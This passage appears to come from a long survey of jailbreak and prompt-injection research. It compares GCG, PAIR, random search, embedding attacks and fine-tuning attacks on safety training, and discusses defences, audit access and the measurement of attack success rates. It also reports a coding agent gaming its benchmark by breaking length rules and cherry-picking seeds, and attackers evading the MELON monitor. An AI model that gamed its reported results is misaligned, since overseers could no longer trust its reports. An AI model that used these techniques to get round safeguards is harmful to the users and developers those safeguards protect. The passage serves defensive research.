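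In Zhao and colleagues' faster version, probe sampling, a much smaller model, GPT-2, scores all 512 candidates, and the target scores a small random sample of them. The more closely the two rankings agree, the fewer of GPT-2's top-ranked candidates the target has to check. This cut the time per step to 2.6 seconds and raised the success rate from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the added randomness helps the search avoid getting stuck. Adding simulated annealing, a standard search technique, cut the time to 1.6 seconds per step, or 13 minutes for 500 steps, with a success rate of 74%. All three success rates are probably too high, since any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as harmful.

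Newer work also points to a weakness in searching deeply from one starting point. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs many short searches and continues only the promising ones. It also gives more weight to the requests that a suffix handles worst, because averaging the loss over all requests favours the easy ones. These changes raised success rates for several GCG-type attacks and took less time. PAIR also did better with many short chains than with a few long ones.

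*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) saves time by predicting the gradient from one of the model's middle layers. This should help most in attacks that compute a gradient for every change, and less in GCG, which computes only one for every 512 candidates.

### Attack algorithms devised by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents began to design better gradient attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attacks with their results. In each round, the agent proposed a new algorithm to search for attack texts, wrote the code, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and read the results.

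The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attacks aimed to make it classify harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics as safe. The agent developed its methods on one request, and the team tested them on 40 others with 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per attack, about three times the compute of the GCG search above. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of requests, while the best methods from two separate agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

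In a second experiment, the agents developed methods for making three small models output random strings of tokens. The team then used these methods, unchanged, for prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model that its developers had trained to resist them. Each method still needed the larger model's gradients to run. The best one succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best older method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings. The goal was only to make the model print "Hacked", so the result shows control over the output rather than real harm.

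Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. The agents also cheated. After running out of real improvements, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. Its reported loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on new requests. Anyone using agents this way therefore needs test cases the agents can't see.

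### Attacks on embeddings and activations

An attacker who controls the whole model doesn't have to use text as input. In an embedding attack, the attacker feeds the model lists of numbers that match no token and adjusts them gradually by following the gradient, as in attacks on image models. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), this attack made Llama-2-7B begin its reply to every request in a harmful set by agreeing, after an average of 8.8 passes forward and back through the model. An activation attack adjusts the numbers in the model's inner layers in the same way.

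Customers of a chatbot can't do either, but these attacks matter to people who run open models. They may also indicate, with little compute, how a model would fare against ordinary attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 open models in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. For each of 300 harmful prompts, they sent 727 attack prompts from six methods, including GCG and PAIR, and counted a success if any of them worked. This took an average of 1,731 seconds of processor time per harmful prompt, compared with about five for an embedding attack.

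The embedding attack predicted well which models would resist the six methods, but so did sending the harmful prompt unchanged, which takes about a second and requires no special access. Across model families, the unchanged prompts ranked models most accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. Neither of the other two low-compute tests exceeded 0.90. The unchanged prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time against all but the weakest models, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often a serious attack would succeed. The ranking also worked well only with at least 50 prompts. With fewer, many models scored exactly zero and the embedding attack ranked them better.

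### Light fine-tuning

The most invasive white-box attacks change the model's weights. Even a small amount of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can undo much of its safety training. Outsiders can fine-tune any open model, and some closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used it to test "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured what was left with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 70% correctly, and guessing would give about 25%. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six that tampered with the model. Results for four of the methods were:

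| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting left the knowledge in the model, though a tester who tried only inputs would have concluded that it was gone. A single training step on 64 biology texts with no hazardous content raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless texts can't have taught the models so much, so it must have restored access to knowledge they already had. The last method in the table held up best, but its model could hardly write fluent text.

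That last case shows why testers should measure general ability along with harm. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of many tampering attacks and defences, measures both.

### How well tampering predicts ordinary attacks

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could reveal a model's vulnerability to input attacks that nobody has invented yet. They saved each unlearning method's model at eight points during training and added one published model, for 65 models in all. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

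Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of how well input attacks would work, usually one that was too high. Results from milder tampering correlated more closely with those from input attacks. Models that were weakened more by changes to their embeddings, the removal of 15% of their weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text also tended to do worse against input attacks. Adding tampering results to a forecast of the worst input attack raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain was modest because results from other input attacks were already good predictors.

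The evidence is limited because all 65 models came from the same original model and most were snapshots of the same few training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. Fine-tuning also beat the input attacks on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, but that sample was too small to show a reliable correlation. Tampering results on the multiple-choice questions also predicted little about results on a different biology test from the institute.

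The input attacks were also fairly weak. GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, at most a tenth of the number Zou and colleagues used. A longer search might have outperformed fine-tuning on more of the models.

### Transfer to closed models

To test transfer from open models to closed ones, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and sent them to five closed models with 388 new requests:

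| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets up to four attempts per request. PaLM-2's figures are also generous because the team sampled eight replies to each attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any reply was harmful.

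Nobody has fully explained why transfer works. Models trained on similar text may develop similar weaknesses. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. The choice of open model matters, since adding Guanaco raised success against Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. The target's difficulty matters too. Zhao and colleagues built suffixes on Llama-2, where 69% succeeded, and the same attack succeeded 89% of the time on Vicuna and 86% on Mistral.

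Transfer can fail if the attacker searches too long. In a 500-step search, success against closed models rose during the first half and then fell as the suffix became too specialised to the open models, where the loss kept improving slightly. Joining three suffixes into one raised success against GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it against GPT-4, which often replied with a question about what the long string meant.

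A failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is safe. Zou and colleagues' transferred attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Claude 2, but the same researchers got the model to comply with a request by first playing a word game that replaced the request's key terms. Andriushchenko and colleagues later got Claude 2 to comply with every request they tried by supplying the first words of its reply.

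### The case for giving auditors more access

Outside auditors of closed models have mostly worked with black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough, even for a product that users reach only through a chat window.

Their first argument is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. Gradients give auditors another way to choose inputs, and lead to seemingly nonsensical strings that a person would be very unlikely to write. Many black-box attacks, including transfer attacks, also depend indirectly on white-box ones, whereas an auditor with the target model's weights could run a white-box attack on it directly.

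The second argument is that some questions are about what a model contains. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden, which matters if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Casper and colleagues also describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander.

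Developers worry that white-box audits could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Contracts and professional rules could bind them to secrecy, as they already bind financial auditors. The researchers also want auditors to have access to documents, training data and the results of internal tests. At a minimum, they want every audit to state what access the auditors had.

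*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. These are good reasons to test the finished product, but such tests do not help with questions about hidden abilities or leaked weights, and the paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

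The claim that white-box attacks are stronger has less support for text than for images. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one defence, but a black-box attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached 98%.

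### Why a failed search gives no upper bound

White-box access only determines what information a search can use, so a poor search can miss failures that a better one might find. A white-box test that finds nothing therefore doesn't establish the worst case, and an ordinary user may still succeed where it failed.

Carlini and colleagues tested the best white-box attacks of the time on cases where a brute-force search had shown that some input would make the model produce the forbidden text. The attacks still failed to find one. On Vicuna, the two attacks they tested succeeded at most 8% of the time. That might have been mistaken for good safety training, but the team predicted that better attacks would break such models. A month later, GCG made Vicuna write exact harmful sentences 88% of the time. The two tests differed in their details, but Vicuna had not become weaker between them.

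Embedding attacks come closer to an upper bound. Every text is also a sequence of embeddings, so if no sequence of a given length could make a model fail, no text of that length could either. In practice, a failed search doesn't prove that no such sequence exists, although searching embeddings is much easier than searching tokens. The bound is also often useless because embedding attacks succeed so easily. Knowing that they break Llama-2 on every request doesn't tell the tester whether any text would. Fine-tuning has no such logical connection to text, so only results like those of Che and colleagues support using it as a cautious estimate.

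Weak searches can make defences look stronger than they are. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the developers of such defences had used search-based attacks at all, they had typically run a standard one such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. *Claudini* proposes that a new defence should at least withstand attacks that AI agents have developed against it.

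White-box access is still useful because it gives testers more ways to find a failure. It also lets them create their own positive control for a search by planting a weakness in a copy of the target.

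## Black-box and gradient-based attacks under equal budgets

One PAIR query and one GCG step take very different amounts of work, so success rates alone don't show which attack achieves more for the same effort. Three studies compare such attacks more directly, and their results conflict. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the computation behind each attack and found that templates and PAIR needed far less of it than gradient search. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, held every attack to the same limit on how unnatural its text could look. Under that limit, gradient search beat PAIR, but a random search that uses no gradients beat both by a wide margin. Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computation and recommend attacks that work directly on text.

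### Counting computation instead of queries

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the computation an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks and measure effort in TFLOPs, each a trillion FLOPs. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs, and computing gradients takes roughly twice as much on top. The cost of one step then depends on the attack:

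- a template attempt costs 2 × N(target) × L(reply) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input);
- a PAIR step costs the same plus 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker's text);
- a GCG step costs the same as a template attempt plus (128 + 3) × 2 × N(target) × L(prompt and suffix).

In the GCG formula, 128 is the number of candidate suffixes the target has to process, and 3 is an allowance for the gradient. For a target with 7 billion parameters, writing a 250-token reply takes 3.5 TFLOPs, while a GCG step on a 100-token prompt takes another 183 TFLOPs. The gradient accounts for only about 2% of that step's compute, and checking candidates accounts for the rest.

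The judge can use more of the budget than the attack. Ehghaghi's team used a judge with 8 billion parameters. At their reported average input length of about 2,000 tokens, one verdict takes 32 TFLOPs, nine times as much compute as generating the reply. When Hughes and colleagues ran best-of-N jailbreaking against inexpensive models such as GPT-4o-mini, the judge accounted for 95% of the dollar cost. An attacker who can tell at a glance whether a reply is useful doesn't need a judge, so counting one overstates the resources that attacker needs, especially for the attacks that use the fewest.

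The published totals don't fit the formulas exactly. Based on the lengths the team gives, a single template attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model should use at least 31 TFLOPs, but they report that templates reached 50% success at 23 TFLOPs. The ratios between attacks are probably more reliable than the totals.

### Ten steps against small open models

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters with 200 HarmBench requests, allowing at most ten steps per request. The template attack picked at random from eight known disguises at each step. The team recorded how many requests had succeeded after ten steps, and how much computation the attack had used per request, on average, when it first reached 50% success. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, they found:

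| Model size (parameters) | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR: TFLOPs to 50% | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% | Success after ten steps (GCG, PAIR, templates) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99%, 99%, 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 | 81%, 97%, 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73%, 97%, 94% |

Against the largest model, GCG used ten times as much computation as PAIR and more than 17 times as much as templates, but succeeded less often.

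The team concludes that larger models resist GCG much better but resist templates only slightly better. The fall in GCG's success from 99% to 73% supports this, but the rise in the compute it uses is weaker evidence. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. Much of the twentyfold rise in GCG's compute would have occurred even if both models had been equally easy to break. The compute used by templates rose less than threefold partly because the judge, which stayed the same size, accounted for nearly all of it on the smallest model.

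Training stage had a less predictable effect. The developers of Tulu 3, a family of open models, published a version after each stage of training, so Ehghaghi's team could attack all four. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. Each cell gives the success rate after ten steps, with the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% in brackets:

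| Tulu 3 version (8 billion parameters) | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any safety training | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% (never) | 42% (never) | 50% (52) |
| After preference optimisation | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

The finished model was easier to break than the version after supervised fine-tuning, whichever attack the team used. The team suggests that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewards for checkable answers may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. The pattern also held on JailbreakBench, another benchmark, but the evidence comes from a single training process.

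Reinforcement learning aimed at safety also had mixed effects. The developers of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B, trained it on attacks written in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original model to 75% on this version, while that of templates fell only from 86% to 83%. GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that GCG's strings look nothing like the training attacks. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

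The protection also varied by topic. With templates, reaching 50% success on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. A tester who mainly cares about cybercrime would miss this difference by looking only at an average over all requests.

An attacker can reduce the computation GCG requires by searching on a small model and using the resulting suffix on a larger one. The team built suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where each pass takes about a sixteenth of the computation needed on an 8-billion-parameter model, and sent them to Qwen3-8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. (The paper's methods section lists a different source model, a version of Tulu 3, but its results consistently refer to Qwen2.5-0.5B.) The success rate levelled off within the ten steps. The team interprets this as a ceiling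 that more computation would not raise, but ten steps are too few to establish that. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, transfer to closed models kept improving for the first half of a 500-step search.

PAIR's high scores are also less reliable because the judge received the attacker model's latest prompt, not the original request. In one of the team's own examples, the original request was for help downloading pirated files undetected. By the tenth step, the prompt had become a request for ways to share open-source software efficiently. The target gave a harmless guide, and the judge marked it unsafe. GCG and templates keep the original request in the prompt, so they can't drift from it. Some of the successes in PAIR's 97% score on the largest Qwen2.5 model may therefore be answers that don't help with the original request.

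### One limit on fluency

GCG produces gibberish that a simple filter can catch, while PAIR writes ordinary sentences. To compare attacks fairly despite this difference, Boreiko and colleagues required every attack to pass the same filter.

The filter uses a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. From the table it estimates P, the probability of each token given the one before. For every run of eight tokens, it then computes the perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is:

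perplexity = (1/P₂ × 1/P₃ × … × 1/P₈)^(1/7)

If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 1,000. The filter blocks a prompt if the perplexity of any run of tokens exceeds 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of natural text stays within.

Without changes, GCG's success fell to 3% or less on every model once the filter was in place, and the random search never succeeded. The team then adapted each attack so that it considered only candidates that would pass. They ran the original and adapted attacks on ten open models of up to 13 billion parameters, with 300 HarmBench requests. All ten models had the system prompt of Llama-2, which tells the model to answer safely. The average success rates were:

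| Attack | No fluency limit | Adapted to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search with log-probabilities | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST, a beam search for suffixes | 10% | 10% |

The random search is Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, with some changes to save computation. It had the highest success rate on all ten models under both conditions, though it reached only about 45% on Gemma-7B. Without the limit, GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models. PAIR's success rate ranged from 2% on several Llama models to 51% on Starling-7B, which suggests that a ten-model average depends heavily on the models chosen.

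Boreiko's team reported each attack's total FLOPs but let each keep its own stopping rules instead of giving them all the same budget. PAIR could run 20 three-round conversations (60 queries), GCG could take 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, and the random search could take 100,000 steps. PAIR's 13% is therefore the result for its usual settings, and it is unclear how PAIR would do with as much computation as the random search. Longer PAIR runs did poorly in earlier tests, but an attacker could use the extra computation to start more short ones.

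On 50 of the requests to Llama-2-7B, the random search succeeded 90% of the time without the filter, at a median of 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPs per request. With the filter, it succeeded 62% of the time and needed a median of 5.2 × 10^16. With a different filter, which measures perplexity with Llama-2 itself, it again succeeded 62% of the time, but the median rose to 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPs.

Boreiko and colleagues consider the more compute-intensive filter misleading. A tester with a fixed budget might run out before breaking it and conclude that it was safer, although an attacker willing to use more compute could succeed as often as before. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue instead that making attacks require more compute could protect a model as well as making them fail. Which view is right depends on how much compute an attack needs. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured for GCG, 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPs would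 take about three hours on one A100. That might discourage a casual user, but hardly anybody with a serious purpose.

A stricter fluency limit would stop more attacks. When the team set the threshold so that only 95% of natural text passed, the random search's success rate rarely exceeded 25% on Llama-2-7B. But a stricter filter also blocks more ordinary text. Even at the looser 99.9% setting, the filter rejected 29% of the requests after translation into German and 69% after translation into Finnish, because the team had built it from mostly English text.

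### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested whether 12 published defences could withstand a determined attacker at all, so they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence and did not try to equalise budgets. Most of the defences failed, but only a few of the tests allow a comparison between kinds of attack.

The only direct comparison with a gradient attack is the one in the previous section, where the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Both were tested against RPO, a defence that adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. A difference of two percentage points so close to the maximum is weak evidence about which method is better, and the team doesn't report the resources either one used.

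The reinforcement-learning attack also had more information than an ordinary user. Part of its reward was the probability the target model assigned to the desired harmful text, so it needed the target's output scores as well as its replies. For each request, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, revising its prompt after each attempt, and the team then updated the attacker's weights. Each round took 160 queries.

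Nasr's team prefers attacks on text because there are so many possible prompts, and because a small change in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour in ways that gradients predict poorly. They also consider existing automated attacks slow and hard to tune. These reasons are sensible, but the RPO test alone doesn't show that gradient-based attacks do worse.

Their search attack, in which a language model revises earlier attempts, needed only the target's visible behaviour and took few queries. They tested it on prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email. It had up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives its success rate and, in brackets, the median number of queries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where it failed:

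| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% (13) | 75% (58) |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) |
| Repeating the user's request | 95% (14) | 69% (38) |
| PIGuard, a filter | 71% (46) | 49% (82) |
| MELON | 89% (20) | 71% (110) |

The benchmark's ready-made attack had failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so all five rows would have looked equally safe by that attack alone. The choice of model also appears to matter at least as much as the choice of defence, since GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with its best defence.

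The MELON defence was easier to beat when the attacker model had a description of it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions again. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that description. With a full description, the attacker model wrote injections that took effect only during the first run, and success rose to 95%.

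### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search by running a competition of 40 challenges, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, a participant wrote text for the agent to find among its materials, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, and the shortest for each challenge won $200, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

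The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. People as a group also needed fewer queries. But the search ran only once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people might have tried it, each starting fresh. Nasr's team expects that several independent runs would improve the search considerably.

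Comparing the search with individuals gives a closer result. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. Three people are too few for a general ranking, and they did not put the same effort into every scenario. The evidence for human red teaming therefore mostly supports using many people with different ideas, though one very good person can still match the search.

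The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of how well a defence works. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 29% of submissions succeeded without the Spotlighting defence and 44% with it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the agent that much more vulnerable. Participants varied in skill, some may have sent many careless attempts, and they didn't have to divide their efforts evenly between the two conditions.

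### Why the results conflict

The main differences between the studies are these:

| | Ehghaghi and colleagues | Boreiko and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search per request | 10 steps, 128 candidates each | 500 steps, 512 candidates each | No set limit |
| Targets | Open models, up to 8 billion parameters | Open models with a safety prompt, up to 13 billion | 12 published defences |
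| What the judge checks | The latest prompt and the reply | The original request and the reply | The attacker's goal, with checks by hand |
| Strongest attacks | Templates and PAIR | Random search with log-probabilities | Reinforcement learning, search and people |

Ehghaghi's team gave GCG at most 1,280 candidates per request, 0.5% of the 256,000 in a standard search. Their result shows that GCG is a bad choice for an attacker who will use only a few hundred TFLOPs, but it can't show what GCG would achieve with more. A standard search on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 100,000 TFLOPs, 250 times the amount at which GCG reached 50% on the largest Qwen2.5 model.

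Yet the short search can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because GCG succeeded on 73% of requests in ten steps against that Qwen2.5 model but on only 28% in up to 500 steps against Boreiko's ten models. PAIR's success rate fell from 97% to 13%. Boreiko's targets were much harder to break, their judge was much stricter, or probably both. The two studies share no target, so their results can't separate these explanations.

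The best attack may also depend on how difficult the target is. When almost any attack works, the best one is whichever uses the fewest resources. This was the case for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, on which all three attacks reached 99% success. When the target resists every ready-made template, only an attack that keeps improving its prompt has much chance. For example, the template used by Andriushchenko and colleagues never worked on Llama-2-7B until they added a long random search.

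Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks that optimise strings of tokens outperform those that use a language model to write prompts. The results for random search support this strongly, but those for GCG support it weakly. GCG's average was only six points above AutoDAN's, and AutoDAN, which uses a language model to vary its prompts, did better than GCG on four of the ten models.

Their result also doesn't support the case for white-box access, because the winning attack needs log-probabilities but no weights or gradients. It can therefore run against a closed model if the provider reveals log-probabilities. The attack also had advantages over GCG besides its search method. It placed the request inside a handwritten template, started from a prepared suffix, used 25 tokens instead of 20 and could take far more steps. Measuring the gradient's contribution would require running both searches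 from the same template and suffix with the same number of FLOPs. The SecAlign study described in the previous section made a similar comparison for a single defence and found no significant benefit from the gradient.

Any count of a template attack's computation omits the human work of writing the template. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a list of jailbreaks copied from the internet would count as an attack that uses zero FLOPs. They argue that such attacks have little value because developers soon patch them. But the eight disguises in Ehghaghi's template attack come from work published in 2023, and they still succeeded on 86% of requests to Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025. Old templates can evidently keep working on open models for years, though a lenient judge may have inflated that figure.

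Reusing a suffix can also greatly reduce the compute needed per request. If a search takes 10^17 FLOPs and the resulting suffix works on 10,000 requests, the search adds only 10 TFLOPs to each, about a quarter of what PAIR needed to reach 50% on the largest Qwen2.5 model. If the suffix works only once, the full 10^17 FLOPs go toward a single request. A fair comparison therefore has to state how many requests the attacker plans to make, and it has to include the time people spent preparing the attack.

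### A fourth study and a counterexample

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured success against FLOPs, but with four kinds of attack: token optimisation, refinement by a language model, repeated sampling with selection, and genetic search. They tested several families and sizes of model and fitted each attack's results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A simple version is

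success = S × (1 − e^(−C/c))

where C is the computation spent, S is the level at which success stops rising, and c sets how soon that happens. If S is 80% and c is 100 TFLOPs, for example, success reaches 51% after 100 TFLOPs and 69% after 200. Two attacks can then differ in speed, in their final level or in both. An attack with a small c and a low S would win on a small budget and lose on a large one, which is one way that studies with different budgets could rank the same attacks differently.

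Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to achieve more per FLOP than token optimisation, in agreement with Ehghaghi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues investigated why by comparing both kinds of update from the same starting state, and found that rewriting the prompt made more effective progress. The shared starting state avoids a problem with the other comparisons, where attacks began from very different prompts. Prompt-based attacks also had high success rates and produced text that was hard to recognise as an attack, so a fluency filter would probably do little to stop them.

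Success also depended strongly on the goal. Wang and colleagues found misinformation easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful output, so a test with a large share of misinformation requests would make every attack appear to need a smaller budget.

*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) describes a white-box attack that steers the model's internal activations while it writes. Against Llama-2-7B behind six defences, the attack used about as many FLOPs per success as prompt-only attacks, or fewer, even though it ran more passes inside the model. White-box methods therefore don't all need as much compute as GCG. The steering attack requires control of the running model, however, so it can't replace PAIR for someone who has only a chat window.

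### Which budget to hold equal

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs because they don't depend on the processor or on how well the code is written. But FLOPs can exaggerate differences that hardly matter in practice. On one graphics processor, running one of the low-compute attacks on 200 requests took half an hour to an hour, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took three to ten hours, or about one to three minutes per request. An attacker who wants a single dangerous answer would not choose between them based on running time.

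For a closed service, the number of queries may matter more than compute, because the provider can charge for each query and ban the sender. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* counts replies from the target and total FLOPs separately, so a reader can see when an attack needs fewer replies but more compute, or the reverse. A transferred GCG suffix is an extreme case, since the attacker does all the searching on other models and may send the target only one query.

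Neither count measures the attacker's ability. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacker models succeed more often, so the same number of FLOPs can produce very different results. Ehghaghi's team used a 7-billion-parameter model to write PAIR's prompts, and a more capable one might have needed fewer steps but more computation for each. Hours of work are a better measure for human attackers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports how many hours experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break frontier models.

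Computation can also measure the defender's effort. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) compares the effects of using more computation for attacks and for adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by including them in its training. Attackers gained more than defenders from extra computation on every model studied, though larger adversarially trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

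The bookshop owner would have to consider more than one budget. A customer who can send 50 messages before someone notices could run PAIR, but not a random search with thousands of steps. If the bot runs on an open model about the size of Llama-2-7B, the customer could run the random search on a copy at home. With the median compute Boreiko and colleagues measured without a filter, the search would take less than half an hour on an A100. The customer could then try the result on the shop's bot with a single message. It might fail because the shop's system prompt differs from the one on the copy, but a test limited to 50 queries through the chat window would not include this attack.

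## When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose a supplier offers the bookshop owner a new bot with an attack success rate of 10%. Attacks on the shop's current bot achieved 50% of their goals but succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, so the new bot may be much safer or slightly worse, depending on which rate the supplier used. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found similar problems in widely cited jailbreak research.

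They argue that two rates can support a claim about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, if the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would break the first condition, however many patients took part. A trial that recorded some dead patients as survivors would break the second.

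An attack success rate estimates the chance that an attack achieves a goal. To define that chance, testers must specify what counts as success, which population of goals they mean, and what the attacker may do. The test then approximates the definition of success with a judge and the population of goals with a list of prompts, and either approximation can be poor. This matters little to a red team that only wants examples of failures.

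### One response against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG.

Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how Huang's team had counted successes. For Generation Exploitation, Huang's team took eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. For GCG, the team ran 500 steps of the search, and the judge evaluated one response to the final suffix. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries, so Generation Exploitation's 89% and GCG's 31% measure different things.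 A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, for instance by using 392 of the suffixes it produces during the search.

Chouldechova's team then reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. On Llama-2-13B, the share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. At low randomness, a model gives much the same answer each time, so a request tends to succeed every time or never. More randomness lowers the chance of success for some requests and raises it slightly above zero for others. The average barely changes, but many more requests have some chance of succeeding over 49 tries. Most of the attack's advantage therefore came from combining random settings with many tries. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, the single-response rate rose more clearly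 with randomness.

### Asking plainly, 50 times

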